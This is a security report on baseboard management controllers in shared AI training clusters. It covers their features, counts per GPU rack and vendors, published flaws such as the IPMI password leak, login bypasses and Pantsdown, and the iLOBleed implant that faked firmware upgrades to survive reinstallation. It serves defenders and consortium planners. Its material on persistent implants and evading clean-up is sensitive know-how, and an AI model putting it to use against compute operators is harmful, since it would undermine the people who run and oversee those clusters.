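# Baseboard management controllers as hiding places for implants in AI clusters

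## What is a baseboard management controller, and where are they in an AI cluster?

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on a server's motherboard that lets administrators manage the server remotely, even when its operating system is not working. A cluster that trains a large AI model contains thousands of BMCs. Without going through the operating system, each can cut its server's power, start it from different software, or rewrite the code it boots from. When several states jointly own such a cluster and do not fully trust one another, each has to worry about who can access the BMCs and what code runs on them.

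Operators accept the risk because they would otherwise have to walk to a server to restart it whenever it hangs so badly that it stops responding over the network. In a building with tens of thousands of servers, servers hang like this all the time. The controller lets operators restart them remotely through out-of-band management, a channel that depends on neither the server's operating system nor its ordinary network connection. The rest of the server, with its main processors, memory, accelerators and operating system, is called the host. The particular fear in a shared cluster is an implant, which is hostile code that someone places in a device so that it stays there for later use.

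### One controller

A controller is a complete computer. In *Lights Out*, an August 2026 conference talk on the security of these devices, HD Moore listed its parts as a processor, working memory, a flash chip, an operating system and a store of accounts, all separate from the host's. The flash chip holds the firmware, the software that runs when the device gets power. Reinstalling the host's operating system or replacing its disks does not change it. The controller's operating system is usually Linux, but the firmware Moore unpacked from iLO, Hewlett Packard Enterprise's controller, was a single 24-megabyte image built on INTEGRITY, a commercial real-time system from Green Hills. Because the accounts are separate, deleting a departing employee's login on the host leaves their login on the controller intact.

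When a server is plugged in but switched off, an auxiliary supply still powers the controller, its memory and its flash. The controller boots and starts listening on the network when mains power arrives, and the host runs its first instruction only after an administrator sends the command to power up. When the host shuts down, the controller keeps running, and according to Moore only removing the mains power stops it. Security software on the host therefore starts after the controller and stops before it.

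An administrator who logs in to a controller gets roughly the powers of someone standing in front of the server with a screwdriver and a USB stick:

- Power: switching the host on or off, or resetting it.
- Console: a live view of the host's screen with working keyboard and mouse, plus the text console that the host offers over a serial line.
- Virtual media: the controller presents itself to the host as a USB drive whose contents come from the administrator's own computer, and the host can boot from it.
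- Firmware updates: new firmware for the controller itself and for the BIOS or UEFI, the code that starts the host.
- Sensors and records: temperatures, fan speeds, power draw, the list of installed parts and the event log.

All of these are product features. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes the same set, notes that some of them work while the host is powered down, and warns that an intruder in the controller can be difficult or even impossible to detect. This is a problem for a jointly owned cluster because a member's own administrator can already use these features with a valid password and no hacking skill.

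Two standard protocols carry the commands. The older one is the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI). Redfish, from the industry standards body DMTF, does the same job over ordinary web protocols and is gradually replacing IPMI, but many controllers still support both.

IPMI's privilege levels, from highest to lowest, are Administrator, Operator, User and Callback. Moore read the required levels out of the vendors' firmware and found that changing the host's power state needed only Operator in 24 of the 25 product entries he compared, and that the serial console needed only Callback in 19 of 22. A "limited" IPMI account may therefore still let its holder change the host's power state or use its serial console, though Moore cautions that what a device enforces has to be measured separately.

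### How commands reach the controller

A controller can have its own network port. One cable runs from the controller to the management network, which connects the controllers to the operators' tools, and a second cable runs from the host to the production network. Each connection has its own switch port and access rules. Most people who describe the controllers as isolated have this layout in mind.

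In the cheaper layout, the controller and the host share one network cable. The controller has no network connector of its own and uses the host's network card, which passes some of the incoming traffic to it over an internal sideband link. Both computers are behind the same switch port, under access rules written for the server. Network World, reporting on Moore's findings, notes that many servers ship this way, and that after a configuration reset the controller may pick up an address on whatever network the cable is connected to. Moore said mistakes like this are the usual reason researchers keep finding tens of thousands of controllers on the open internet.

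The board designer decides which layouts are possible, but on many servers a management command can switch the controller from its own port to the shared one. Dell, Lenovo and Cisco require an administrator account for that command. On Huawei's servers, by Moore's reading, an Operator account is enough. A consortium that inspects the cabling only once, at installation, may therefore miss a later switch to the shared port.

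The host can also reach its controller without an external cable, through an internal link called the host interface, which the two use to exchange commands. In its traditional form, known as KCS, this link lets the host's operating system send IPMI commands to the controller without separate credentials. On OpenBMC, a widely used open-source firmware, these commands run with administrator rights by default, so anyone with full control of the host can create an account on the controller. Operators can restrict the channel with a filter, but they have to turn it on. This traffic does not cross the management network, so a firewall there cannot stop it.

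The link also works in the other direction. The controller supplies the host with a keyboard and with disks to boot from, and on some models it can read and write part of the host's memory over PCIe, the internal bus that connects processors to graphics chips and network cards. Moore says that neither side authenticates the other, which is a fair description of the older interfaces. Some newer equipment does use authentication. NVIDIA's manual for the switches inside its GPU racks describes an internal Ethernet-over-USB link on which the switch's operating system logs in to the controller over Redfish, with a password derived from a security chip.

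### The controllers in a GPU rack

Many current clusters are built from whole racks. One such rack, NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, connects 72 accelerators (GPUs, the chips that do the training arithmetic) through a fast internal network called NVLink. NVIDIA's *Hardware* lists 18 compute trays, 9 NVLink switch trays, power shelves and two Ethernet switches for management in the rack.

Each compute tray has two main processors and four GPUs. The tray has a BMC with its own one-gigabit port, and a Host Management Controller, or HMC, shares the work of managing the tray's hardware. In NVIDIA's eight-GPU servers, the corresponding part is on the GPU tray. Each compute tray also has two BlueField-3 cards for storage and management traffic. A BlueField card is a network card with a full computer on it, and it has its own BMC and management port. A single tray, which is usually counted as one server, therefore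 has three management ports and at least four controllers.

The BlueField controllers matter more than the term "network card" suggests. According to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*, the card in the successor rack, the GB300 NVL72, runs in a mode where traffic to the host first passes through a virtual switch on the card's own processor cores. The card's BMC manages the card, and NVIDIA also intends it to manage the rack. According to the same document, this BMC has an external root of trust, a component that checks the firmware of the others and is itself assumed to be correct.

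The four ConnectX cards in each GB200 tray carry the training traffic between servers. They run updatable firmware, but NVIDIA lists no management port for them, and the count below excludes them.

Each NVLink switch tray also has a BMC. It keeps working while the tray's main processor reboots, and it can update that processor's firmware. NVIDIA says the BMC is for recovery and attestation, in which a device provides a signed report of the firmware it has loaded. The power shelves, which convert mains power to the roughly 50 volts that the trays run on, have controllers too. Lenovo's *Management options* describes the shelf's controller as handling power management, logs and firmware updates, with a web page for administrators. This controller is not strictly a BMC, but an attacker who controlled it could presumably cut power to a rack.

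The sums then come out as follows, assuming one HMC per compute tray and one controller per power shelf.

| Controllers per rack | GB200 NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute tray BMCs | 18 × 1 = 18 | 18 × 1 = 18 |
| Compute tray HMCs | 18 × 1 = 18 | 18 × 1 = 18 |
| BlueField-3 BMCs | 18 × 2 = 36 | 18 × 1 = 18 |
| NVLink switch tray BMCs | 9 × 1 = 9 | 9 × 1 = 9 |
| Subtotal | 81 | 63 |
| Power shelf controllers | 8 × 1 = 8 | 8 × 1 = 8 |
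| Total | 89 | 71 |

The GB300 figure is lower because its trays have one BlueField card where the GB200's have two.

At 72 accelerators per rack, 10,000 accelerators need 139 racks. That gives 139 × 89 = 12,371 controllers with the older rack and 139 × 71 = 9,869 with the newer one, or roughly one controller per accelerator.

The least certain part of the count of 81 is the number of HMCs, since NVIDIA does not give the number per tray. The investor press supports the total. Zonebourse's *Aspeed*, a French profile of the leading chip designer, counts four BMC chips in each of 18 compute trays and one in each of 9 network trays, which also makes 81. Quartr's *ASPEED Technology (5274) Investor presentation summary* (2026) gives up to 81 per NVL72 rack. These two sources are probably not independent, as both seem to go back to ASPEED, which sells the chips. An earlier ASPEED presentation, which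 Quartr summarises with figures from 2024, gave 87 for the GB200 rack, and nothing published explains the difference. The highest figure is 120 per rack, a claim by ASPEED's rival Nuvoton that Liu reports in *Nuvoton BMC demand grows as per-rack chip count rises to 120*. That is well above either column of the table, so Nuvoton is either describing a different rack or also counting smaller chips.

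A cluster of conventional eight-GPU servers has fewer controllers. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 25.12.1* lists a host BMC and an HMC on the GPU tray, so each server has two controllers for eight accelerators. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators would need 1,250 servers, which contain 2,500 controllers, not counting those on network cards.

These figures cover only the GPU servers and racks. A working cluster also has storage servers and machines that schedule jobs. NVIDIA's reference design for the GB300 assumes 12 management servers, each with a BMC. They add little to the count, but they control the rest of the cluster. The two management switches in each rack (278 across 139 racks) are also computers, and they carry the rack's BMC traffic.

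The twelve thousand devices run a much smaller number of different programs. NVIDIA's update guide for the GB200 rack lists ten firmware and software packages, and five of them cover every controller in the table: the compute BMC, the HMC, the BlueField card, the switch BMC and the power shelf. A consortium that wanted to read the code would have five packages to read. Checking that each of the twelve thousand devices is running that code is a separate and harder job. This uniformity also helps an attacker, because an altered package that gets into the update process reaches every device of its type.

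### Who makes the chips and the firmware

ASPEED Technology, of Hsinchu in Taiwan, is the largest supplier of baseboard management controller chips, with 70 percent of the world market in November 2024 according to the Taipei Times (2024). Zonebourse put its share above 70 percent in 2026. ASPEED was already large when it bought a competing line, Emulex Pilot, from the American chipmaker Broadcom in 2016. ASPEED Technology (2026) says the deal confirmed its first place in the market. Zonebourse names Nuvoton, also Taiwanese, and Renesas of Japan as the main rivals.

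Nuvoton is the ASPEED competitor most worth watching. In early 2025, Huang and Wang reported in *Nuvoton readies Microsoft co-developed BMC chip for mass production in 2025* that it had developed a BMC chip with Microsoft. Liu (2026) reports in *Nuvoton expects BMC shipments to expand in 2027 as CSPs, startups join* that the company forecasts faster growth in 2027 than in 2026, with new cloud providers among its customers. Even if Nuvoton takes a large share of the market from ASPEED, the chips would still mostly come from designers in Taiwan.

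ASPEED designs its chips, and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that also makes NVIDIA's GPUs, manufactures them. Assemblers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron then mount them on the boards. Zonebourse asks whether the Pentagon or Microsoft could keep trusting these chips if Taiwan came under Beijing's control. Any consortium with members on different sides of that question will ask it too. The same article describes the BMC as a low-tech part that is much easier to copy than a GPU, and suggests that the large cloud companies may eventually design their own. That is plausible for the chip, but the firmware is a large body of code and would take longer to replace.

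BMC firmware comes from a handful of sources. American Megatrends (AMI), a US company, sells MegaRAC, which server makers adapt and ship under their own names. OpenBMC is a free, Linux-based alternative that anyone can build and modify. Network World lists Supermicro's newest generation, NVIDIA's BlueField cards, Intel and Google among its users. Cloudflare, which runs servers in hundreds of cities, announced a move to OpenBMC because it found proprietary firmware less transparent and more cumbersome to maintain, as Chamorro and Weekly explained in *Cloudflare’s approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities*. Some large server makers have their own firmware, notably Dell with iDRAC and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) with iLO.

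Server makers' own controllers, such as HPE's iLO, are well known in security research, which can make them seem more common than they are. Seminara and Fernandez (2026), analysts at the market research firm IDC, put Dell at 10.0 percent of world server revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025, followed by Supermicro, also American, at 9.5 percent, the Chinese firms IEIT Systems and Lenovo at about 4 percent each, and HPE at 3.1 percent. Companies outside the top five took more than two thirds of the revenue. Revenue is a poor proxy for the number of controllers, particularly now that one GPU rack costs as much as many ordinary servers, but a flaw found only in iLO clearly affects a small part of the market.

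The firmware families are also becoming less distinct. Moore names Dell among the companies that now build on OpenBMC, and he ran the software of Dell's newest controller, iDRAC10, on an emulated Nuvoton board. Zonebourse reports that NVIDIA has replaced ASPEED's software with its own, which still runs only on ASPEED's chips. A buyer who picks two server brands for diversity may therefore get the same chip or login code in both.

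Because this firmware is shared, a single mistake can affect many products. When NVIDIA's security team found flaws in AMI's firmware, AMI had to coordinate repairs across its whole customer base, because many other companies' servers also used the code. OpenBMC has the same problem, but no single vendor coordinates the repairs. A login flaw in OpenBMC that Moore disclosed in 2026 affected the products built on it at the same time.

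## How have people broken into these controllers?

Attackers can reach a controller over the network, from the host it manages, or through the software that administers the cluster. Most published research concerns the network route, probably because anyone can scan the internet for exposed controllers. In a jointly owned cluster, the members' own staff are a bigger worry than outsiders. They already log in to hosts, run the cluster software and may work on the management network, whereas an outsider would first have to break in to get that access.

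### The password leak in IPMI

The best-known weakness is in the IPMI standard itself. Under IPMI 2.0, which dates from 2004, the controller sends anyone who starts to log in a value computed from the account's password and some numbers that both sides already know, before they have proved that they know the password. An attacker can save this value, run password guesses through the same computation on their own machine, and see which one matches. These guesses never reach the controller, so it doesn't record failed logins or lock the account.

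The security researcher Dan Farmer published the problem in 2013, and it is listed as CVE-2013-4786 in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. There is still no patch, and The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) quotes Dell calling it "an inherent problem with the specification". During login, the controller and the administrator are each supposed to prove that they have the password. The controller's proof lets administrators tell that they have not connected to an impostor, and the standard requires the controller to send it first. A device that withheld this proof would break the standard, and ordinary IPMI tools would presumably not log in to it.

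Moore also points out that every IPMI password is stored on the board in recoverable form, because the controller needs the actual password to compute its reply. Most login systems keep only a one-way hash, which can be used to check a password but not to recover it. The severity of the risk depends on where the manufacturer puts the decryption key. Moore found that Lenovo keeps a separate key in a security chip on each board, while Supermicro uses one key for all units and ships it inside the public firmware. If operators reuse a password across a cluster, an attacker with one stolen Supermicro board could recover the password for the rest.

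An attacker still has to guess the password, which is often easy. Lava, an Israeli security company, searched the internet in May 2026 and found 36,872 controllers answering IPMI, of which 24,650 gave out the password-derived value. Lava estimated that an attacker could crack about a third of the captured values using public word lists or knowledge of how manufacturers compose factory passwords.

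Random factory passwords can also be cracked quickly. According to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026), Supermicro gives each server its own password in a published format that allows about 141 trillion combinations, and eight GPUs could try them all in an estimated hour. HPE's factory passwords are shorter, and a lab server with eight GPUs needed only 32 seconds. Lava also tested two servers with current Supermicro boards at an American GPU rental company, whose policy permits such tests, and recovered both passwords.

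Anyone who can run jobs on an AI cluster has access to far more than eight GPUs. If the controllers still have their factory passwords, a consortium member can break in with only a route to the management network and some idle computing time. A long random password chosen by the operators would resist this attack, since each extra character multiplies the number of possible passwords.

Farmer's 2013 research covered two other defects: a mode that turns off authentication for anyone who knows a valid username, and logins with a blank username. Administrators can disable both, and most have. Moore's 2026 scan found 40,634 internet hosts that answered IPMI. Of these, 1.7 percent completed a session without a password, 18.7 percent accepted a blank username, and 59.4 percent gave out the password-derived value. Lava's scan implies a rate of 67 percent for that leak in a slightly smaller group,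 so the two separate scans roughly agree.

### Web logins that attackers could skip

Switching IPMI off stops the leak but leaves the controller's web interface running, which also serves Redfish. Moore's scan found Redfish on 84,765 hosts, about twice as many as IPMI.

The most serious web flaw on record is CVE-2024-54085, in AMI's MegaRAC firmware. Eclypsium, a firmware security company, discovered it and disclosed it in March 2025. An attacker who could reach the web interface could bypass the login and take complete control of the controller, so the flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. runZero's *Latest AMI MegaRAC BMC vulnerabilities* records that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June 2025. CISA lists a flaw there when it has evidence that somebody has used it in an attack, though the entry does not identify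 the victims.

Moore says this was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, but criminals had already used others. His chronology includes a 2017 flaw in HPE's iLO, which he calls the most exploited iLO bug, and the JungleSec ransomware of 2018. By 2021, researchers had found an implant in iLO firmware.

Cisco fixed a similar flaw in April 2026. Its controllers mishandled requests to change a password, so an attacker without an account could set a new password for any user, including the administrator. Help Net Security's *Cisco IMC auth bypass vulnerability allows attackers to alter user passwords (CVE-2026-20093)* (2026) reported no known attacks at the time. The flaw affected general-purpose servers and appliances based on them, including systems for managing firewalls. An AI cluster could easily have such machines at its edge even if it trains on different hardware.

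### From the host

Someone with full control of a host may not need the controller's password. The clearest example is Pantsdown (CVE-2019-6260), which Smith, Jeffery and Stanley disclosed in January 2019. ASPEED's controller chips contain several hardware bridges through which the host can read and write the controller's memory. On the AST2400 and AST2500, these bridges were open by default. An administrator on the host could use them to change the controller's running software or the firmware in its flash, without sending traffic over the management network or leaving a login record on the controller.

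Firmware can close the bridges but cannot remove them from the silicon, so the protection depends on each server maker remembering to close them. Moore says affected parts shipped for years after the disclosure. It is less clear how far the problem extends to the newer AST2600. Moore gave two versions of his talk in August 2026. His slides for the Black Hat conference name only the older chips, but his slides for DEF CON, another security conference, add the AST2600 and warn that the protective settings can be undone later. Buyers of AST2600 boards should therefore test the bridges.

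This route matters for a shared cluster because one member's team might have full control of a server this week and another member's team next week. If the bridges are open, the first team could alter the controller before handing the server over, and wiping the disks would not undo the change. Companies that rent out whole servers have the same problem with successive customers, and Moore notes that they disable the host interface for this reason.

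HPE's iLO has a deliberate feature with a similar effect. A program with full rights on the host can manage the controller as an administrator without a controller password, because the controller accepts the request based on where it came from. By default, OpenBMC accepts host commands on the same basis, as covered above.

Moore also describes an attack from a component inside the server. The controller queries power supplies, network cards and GPU boards for information about themselves over an internal management bus, then processes their replies. Nothing on the bus authenticates the components, and Moore found errors in the code that reads the replies. A counterfeit card, or a genuine one with malicious firmware, could in principle exploit such errors to attack the controller. His slides include no case of anyone planting such a part. GPU servers have many components that run their own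 firmware, so the possibility deserves more study than it has had.

### From the software that runs the cluster

Operators with thousands of servers manage them with provisioning software, which installs an operating system on a machine, wipes it after use and prepares it for the next job. To do this, the software needs network access to every controller and a working password for each. A flaw in the software can give its users the same access.

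In July 2026, OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) disclosed a flaw in Ironic, the component of the open-source cloud system OpenStack that provisions physical servers. A user with permission to deploy a server through Ironic could include raw IPMI commands among the deployment steps, and Ironic would pass them to that server's controller. Users who could start custom cleaning or servicing jobs could do the same. Ironic's designers had restricted one route for raw commands to system administrators, but these other routes bypassed that restriction. Dmitry Tantsur of Red Hat and Tuomo Tanskanen of Ericsson found the flaw, CVE-2026-54423. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54423* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 8.2 out of 10.

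This case is more realistic for a consortium than most of the internet research, because the attacker is an authorised user with no controller password and no connection to the management network. A consortium could separate its networks perfectly, let each member deploy only on its own servers, and still let every member send commands to the controllers in those servers. OpenStack's patches block raw commands in the deployment steps that ordinary users control. OpenStack warned that some clouds relied on those commands and would have to change their procedures.

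Ironic had another vulnerability in 2026. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-42510* describes a flaw in Ironic's remote console feature that could let an attacker run IPMI management commands, but only if the operator had chosen a non-default console setup.

Either flaw can affect an AI cluster only if the cluster uses Ironic. NVIDIA has its own product for this work, NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller, and disclosed 14 flaws in it in September 2026. The Japanese news site Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) reports that the worst, rated 9.8, was a login credential written into the program's code, and that version 2.0 fixes all 14. The article does not discuss BMCs, but software that manages physical servers through their whole life normally has access to their BMCs, so anyone who took it over would probably get that access too.

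### NVIDIA takes one firmware apart

NVIDIA's offensive security researchers, who attack equipment that the company uses or sells, showed what a determined team can do with one product when they examined AMI's firmware. Moore dates this work to 2023. The team had no source code and reverse-engineered the firmware from a device image. They found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits.

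The team began with the IPMI leak, which on this firmware requires a valid username. The controller took slightly longer to reject a username when its first letters were right, so they could work out a valid one by measuring response times. They could then guess the password offline. They also found an error in the login code that let an attacker run their own program on the controller before logging in. NVIDIA says this exploit was not difficult to write because the firmware lacked the memory-error protections that ordinary operating systems have had for years.

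Other flaws required a valid login but gave the user much more access than the product was supposed to allow. The firmware encrypted its user database but kept the keys beside it, and the team extracted every username and password through one interface. An undocumented interface let them read and write the memory of a running program on the controller. An administrator who is only supposed to restart servers could use flaws like these to collect colleagues' passwords and run their own code.

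The team then used the controller's remote console to change the host's startup settings and get a command line on the host without a host password. Secure Boot, which makes the host start only software with an approved signature, was off on this machine. The researchers showed that this made little difference, because they could also switch Secure Boot off from the controller by writing to the chip that holds the host's startup settings. NVIDIA stresses that they tested this and it worked.

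AMI patched the flaws. NVIDIA's article uses a DGX H100, one of its eight-GPU AI servers, to illustrate the controller's role and mentions affected NVIDIA customers, so the problem reached NVIDIA's own products. The article does not list which of the nine exploits worked on which model. The study covers one firmware family at one point in time, and later versions may be much more secure.

### Moore's search through 282 firmware versions

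Moore's 2026 study covers far more products. He is a co-founder of runZero, which sells software that scans networks and identifies the devices on them. He and his colleagues collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, including makers of power equipment and serial console servers as well as BMCs. They could unpack 168 of them into a complete set of files with standard tools and no secret keys.

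The team used language models to help search the code. From 1 July to 2 August 2026, the models processed 38 billion tokens (word fragments). Nearly all of this was text that the models read repeatedly, and they generated only 161 million tokens. The team used about half of the total to measure how common the flaws were and 6 percent to develop exploits.

Moore compared eight models on a single module of HPE's firmware, using a list of 12 known issues that the team had checked against the code. Six of the issues turned up in all eight models' results, but two others each turned up in only one. Some models also reported security checks that did not exist. He therefore ran several models on the same code and looked for agreement. Most leads were wrong, and the team kept write-ups of 396 failed experiments.

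The team tested the surviving findings in emulation, running the firmware on a simulated controller, and then where possible on real hardware, using nine servers of five models from two vendors. They confirmed 123 findings, 9 of them critical and 14 high in severity, and drafted 35 advisories for eight vendors. It would be misleading to call all 123 BMC vulnerabilities, because 11 are in products from Lantronix and 9 in products from Eaton, companies known for console servers and power equipment rather than server controllers.

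Many of the worst flaws are mistakes in the IPMI login sequence. The standard makes each step depend on the one before, but some firmware accepted steps out of order or checked them against leftover data. Network World describes a flaw in OpenBMC that lets an attacker log in as any user, because the firmware can check the login against a default key in its own public code instead of the user's password. Supermicro had added a special login mode with a fixed password to stop the 2013 leak, but that mode became a way to bypass the login.

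Another mistake appeared in three separate codebases. After the controller and the administrator agree to encrypt and authenticate their commands, the controller still accepts commands with neither protection. An attacker who can watch an open session can insert commands that run with that session's rights. Monitoring systems often keep such sessions open, so a member who can observe monitoring traffic on a shared management network might be able to exploit them.

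Exploiting most of the 123 findings requires a valid login. Security teams usually give such flaws a lower priority, which is reasonable when the attacker is an outsider. In a consortium, however, the members' administrators already have logins, and the main protection is the division of rights between them. Any flaw that gives a limited account full rights defeats that protection.

Moore used four chains of flaws, across three vendors' firmware, to gain administrator rights without a login. He says that replacing the firmware was harder and getting from there into the host was harder still, and his results vary a lot by product. However, an administrator can already control how the host starts, which on many servers is enough to take over its operating system.

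The evidence for this is good but incomplete. Moore presented his results in conference slides and removed some technical details while vendors worked on fixes. He released the scanning tool as open source, so others can check part of the work. runZero also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that companies do not know what is on their networks.

### How many controllers are open to attack

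Moore's Black Hat slides compare devices on the public internet with an anonymised sample from inside organisations' networks. The middle rows count devices that his scanner flagged as open to an attacker with no credential, excluding those where the attacker would first have to crack a leaked password.

| | Public internet | Internal networks |
|---|---|---|
| Devices in the sample | 125,430 | 130,448 |
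| No credential needed, flaws known before the study | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| No credential needed, with the new flaws added | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |
| Gave out the password-derived value | 23,288 (18.6%) | 61,817 (47.4%) |

The press mostly used another series, from the DEF CON slides, in which the share rose from 12 to 30 percent internally and from 8 to 21 percent on the internet. That series also counts default and weak passwords, which probably explains its higher starting point.

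The internet column counts all 126,151 hosts that answered the scan, but Moore classified 27,796 of them, or 22 percent, as decoys set up to attract and study attackers, and his scanner skipped those. Without the decoys, the 28,785 open devices are about 29 percent of the remaining hosts, almost exactly the internal rate. The password leak is still much more common on the internal networks, at 47 percent against about 24.

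The internal sample is more relevant to a consortium, whose controllers would sit on a closed network. It shows that many operators rely on the closed network for protection and neglect the devices on it. But the sample comes from runZero's customers, who are not a random selection of organisations, and Moore does not separate out AI clusters. A new cluster with well-run controllers could score far better than 29 percent. A cluster of identical controllers could score close to zero or close to 100 percent, since either all of them would have a given flaw or none would.

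### After the August talks

runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists eight affected product families: OpenBMC, Supermicro, HPE iLO, Dell iDRAC, AMI MegaRAC, H3C, Fujitsu and Raritan. The company said it would publish the details of each flaw as the disclosure process for it ended. On 15 September 2026 Moore's company published its disclosure on OpenBMC, covering critical flaws that let attackers bypass the login or raise their privileges.

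A week later, a runZero researcher published *CVE-2024-38508, an N-day story* (todb, 2026), which analyzes an older Lenovo flaw and describes how the team came across it during the same project. The flaw, which already had a CVE number from 2024, gives an attacker the highest rights on the controller's own operating system.

A flaw that IBM scored at only 6.5 may be more important for a consortium. IBM's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2026-7868* reports that users with read-only accounts on the OpenBMC firmware of its Power servers could make themselves administrators. IBM has released a fix. One member would naturally give another a read-only account so that it could monitor the controllers without changing them. On unpatched Power servers, that account would have let the observer take full control.

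### Which of these flaws reach AI hardware

The evidence is strongest for equipment that AI clusters share with other data centres. Lava's two cracked passwords came from current servers at a GPU rental company, and Network World reports that some of the exposed devices Moore found have a million dollars' worth of GPUs behind a web login with no password. Moore's table of attack results also includes NVIDIA's BlueField-3 card, which runs OpenBMC, so the September disclosure directly concerns the GB200 and GB300 racks.

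Much of the rest concerns ordinary servers, often old ones. Moore found 694 working HPE controllers that still had their factory password, and 669 of them were iLO 4, a generation that HPE has replaced. He had searched only the simpler of HPE's two password formats, so the near absence of newer models is little evidence of their safety. His demonstrations of reading and writing host memory also worked best on iLO 4. The IBM flaw affects Power servers, and the original Pantsdown research dealt with chips for which ASPEED has since released successors.

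The largest gap in the published testing is the GB200 compute tray. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators in GB200 racks has about 2,500 compute-tray BMCs, which control the hosts that do the training. NVIDIA's published study predates those racks, and the seven products in Moore's Black Hat results table do not include a GB200 compute tray. A consortium would have to commission a test of the tray, and each member would probably want its own experts to take part.

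## What implants have been found, and how do they survive a wiped server?

The only publicly documented BMC implant that attackers have used against real victims is iLOBleed, which the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described on 28 December 2021 after finding it in HPE servers. The other commonly cited cases are a researchers' test that made a harmless change, extortion by criminals who used the controller without planting anything in it, and press allegations about Supermicro boards that nobody has independently confirmed.

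### Why reinstalling the server is not enough

Administrators who suspect a break-in usually wipe the server's disks and reinstall the operating system. This leaves everything on the controller's flash chip in place, including its firmware, settings and accounts.

The simplest thing to leave on that chip is an extra account. An attacker can create one while they have access and log in again months later, although anyone who lists the accounts can see it. Altered settings are harder to spot. Moore describes a product line in which hostile code could survive in the controller's saved settings, and he confirmed this on about four generations of it. The firmware was unmodified, so comparing it with the vendor's original would have shown no difference. Resetting the controller did not remove the code.

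Altered firmware gives an attacker the most control, since it determines everything the controller does, including what administrators see on its web page. It can also survive an attempt to install a clean copy, because the controller carries out its own updates. When an administrator uploads a file, the code already running on the controller receives it, checks it and writes it to flash. If that code is hostile, it can discard the file and display a success message. Checking the version number afterwards doesn't help, because the same code supplies the number.

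To be sure of a clean copy of the firmware, a technician has to bypass the running code, such as by connecting a programmer directly to the flash chip, or replace the board. At ten minutes per device, rewriting the 12,371 controllers that go with 10,000 accelerators in GB200 racks would take about 2,060 hours, roughly a working year for one person. Altered firmware is harder to install on controllers that accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, if the signature check works.

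The clean-up also has to cover both the host and the controller. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* points out that iLO can update the host's UEFI, so an attacker in the controller could install a second implant there. On boards where the host can write to the controller's flash, an attacker on the host could likewise install an implant in the controller. If an administrator cleaned only one of the two, the other could reinfect it. This is an inference from how the machines work, and the iLOBleed reports do not describe such a pair of implants.

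### iLOBleed

Amnpardaz, based in Tehran, develops the Padvish antivirus. From 2020 it investigated several incidents in which attackers had hidden in iLO to stay in networks after victims reinstalled the operating system, according to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* (2021). The victims were Iranian organisations, but Amnpardaz did not name them or say how many there were.

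The implant is a rootkit, hostile software that conceals its own presence. The attackers had added a module to the firmware of iLO 4, the controller in HPE's Gen8 and Gen9 servers. Nobody has established how they got it there. SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers* reports that Amnpardaz described two possible routes. One is the controller's own network port, and the other is the host's operating system, from which a user with full rights can reach the controller. The second route could work even if the iLO network cable was unplugged.

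iLOBleed was hard to remove because it faked firmware upgrades. When an administrator tried to install a newer version, the implant blocked the installation and produced the messages and log entries of a successful one. It also extracted the new version number and displayed it in the web console. Administrators who followed HPE's advice to keep their firmware current would have believed they had the latest security fixes.

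The attackers overlooked the design of the web interface, which HPE had changed considerably between versions. Eclypsium reproduces a screenshot in which an infected controller displays version 2.55 on the interface of version 2.30. *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security*, by the security company Critical Insight, describes a blue graphic on the old login page and a black and white one on the new page. Amnpardaz recommended looking at the page as the best way to find infected servers, but warned that the attackers might correct it. Critical Insight thought they might already have done so.

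By the time Amnpardaz found the implant, the attackers had set it to wipe the server's disks at intervals, so it could destroy the data again if the victim restored the server. Amnpardaz thought the attackers wanted to hide their tracks and had not expected anyone to find the implant.

Amnpardaz considered the implant costly enough to be the work of an advanced persistent threat, a well-resourced group that stays in a network for a long time. It also thought that using the implant to destroy data was a blatant mistake, because victims whose disks are wiped start looking for a cause. The attackers may have already used their access for something less noticeable and wiped the disks when they no longer needed it. There is no published evidence of this, and The Record reports only the wiping.

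Amnpardaz did not name a culprit, and no one else has confirmed one. SecurityWeek notes that the United States and Israel are suspected of past cyberattacks on Iran, but it has no evidence connecting either country to iLOBleed.

### Which HPE servers were at risk

In a customer notice first issued on 6 January 2022, HPE (2022) attributed the problem to CVE-2017-12542, an iLO 4 flaw that it had disclosed and fixed in 2017. It said that iLO 2, iLO 3 and iLO 5 were not affected and told customers to install the 2017 update. Moore calls this flaw the most exploited iLO bug.

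Eclypsium disagreed about the newer machines, saying that Gen10 servers with iLO 5 could also be affected, despite their hardware root of trust, if an attacker could downgrade the firmware. A downgrade replaces the current version with an older one that the manufacturer also signed, bringing back old flaws that the attacker can then use.

A participant who claimed to work for Amnpardaz raised a further objection on HPE's customer forum, in *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022). The participant wrote that the company had seen attacks affect the firmware of fully patched servers from G7 to G10, although it had found the persistent implant only in iLO 4. The participant also wrote that an attacker could downgrade a patched server's firmware, infect it and then upgrade it again. iLO 5 had a setting to prevent downgrades, but it was off by default, and older servers lacked it.

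These accounts are mostly consistent. HPE was describing the 2017 flaw, which its update fixed, and nobody has published a sample of iLOBleed from an iLO 5. But HPE's advice was incomplete for the customers most at risk. The update could not clean a controller that was already infected, because the implant faked the installation, and it could not protect a server that still accepted older firmware. The claim about attacks on G10 servers is weaker because it rests on one forum post.

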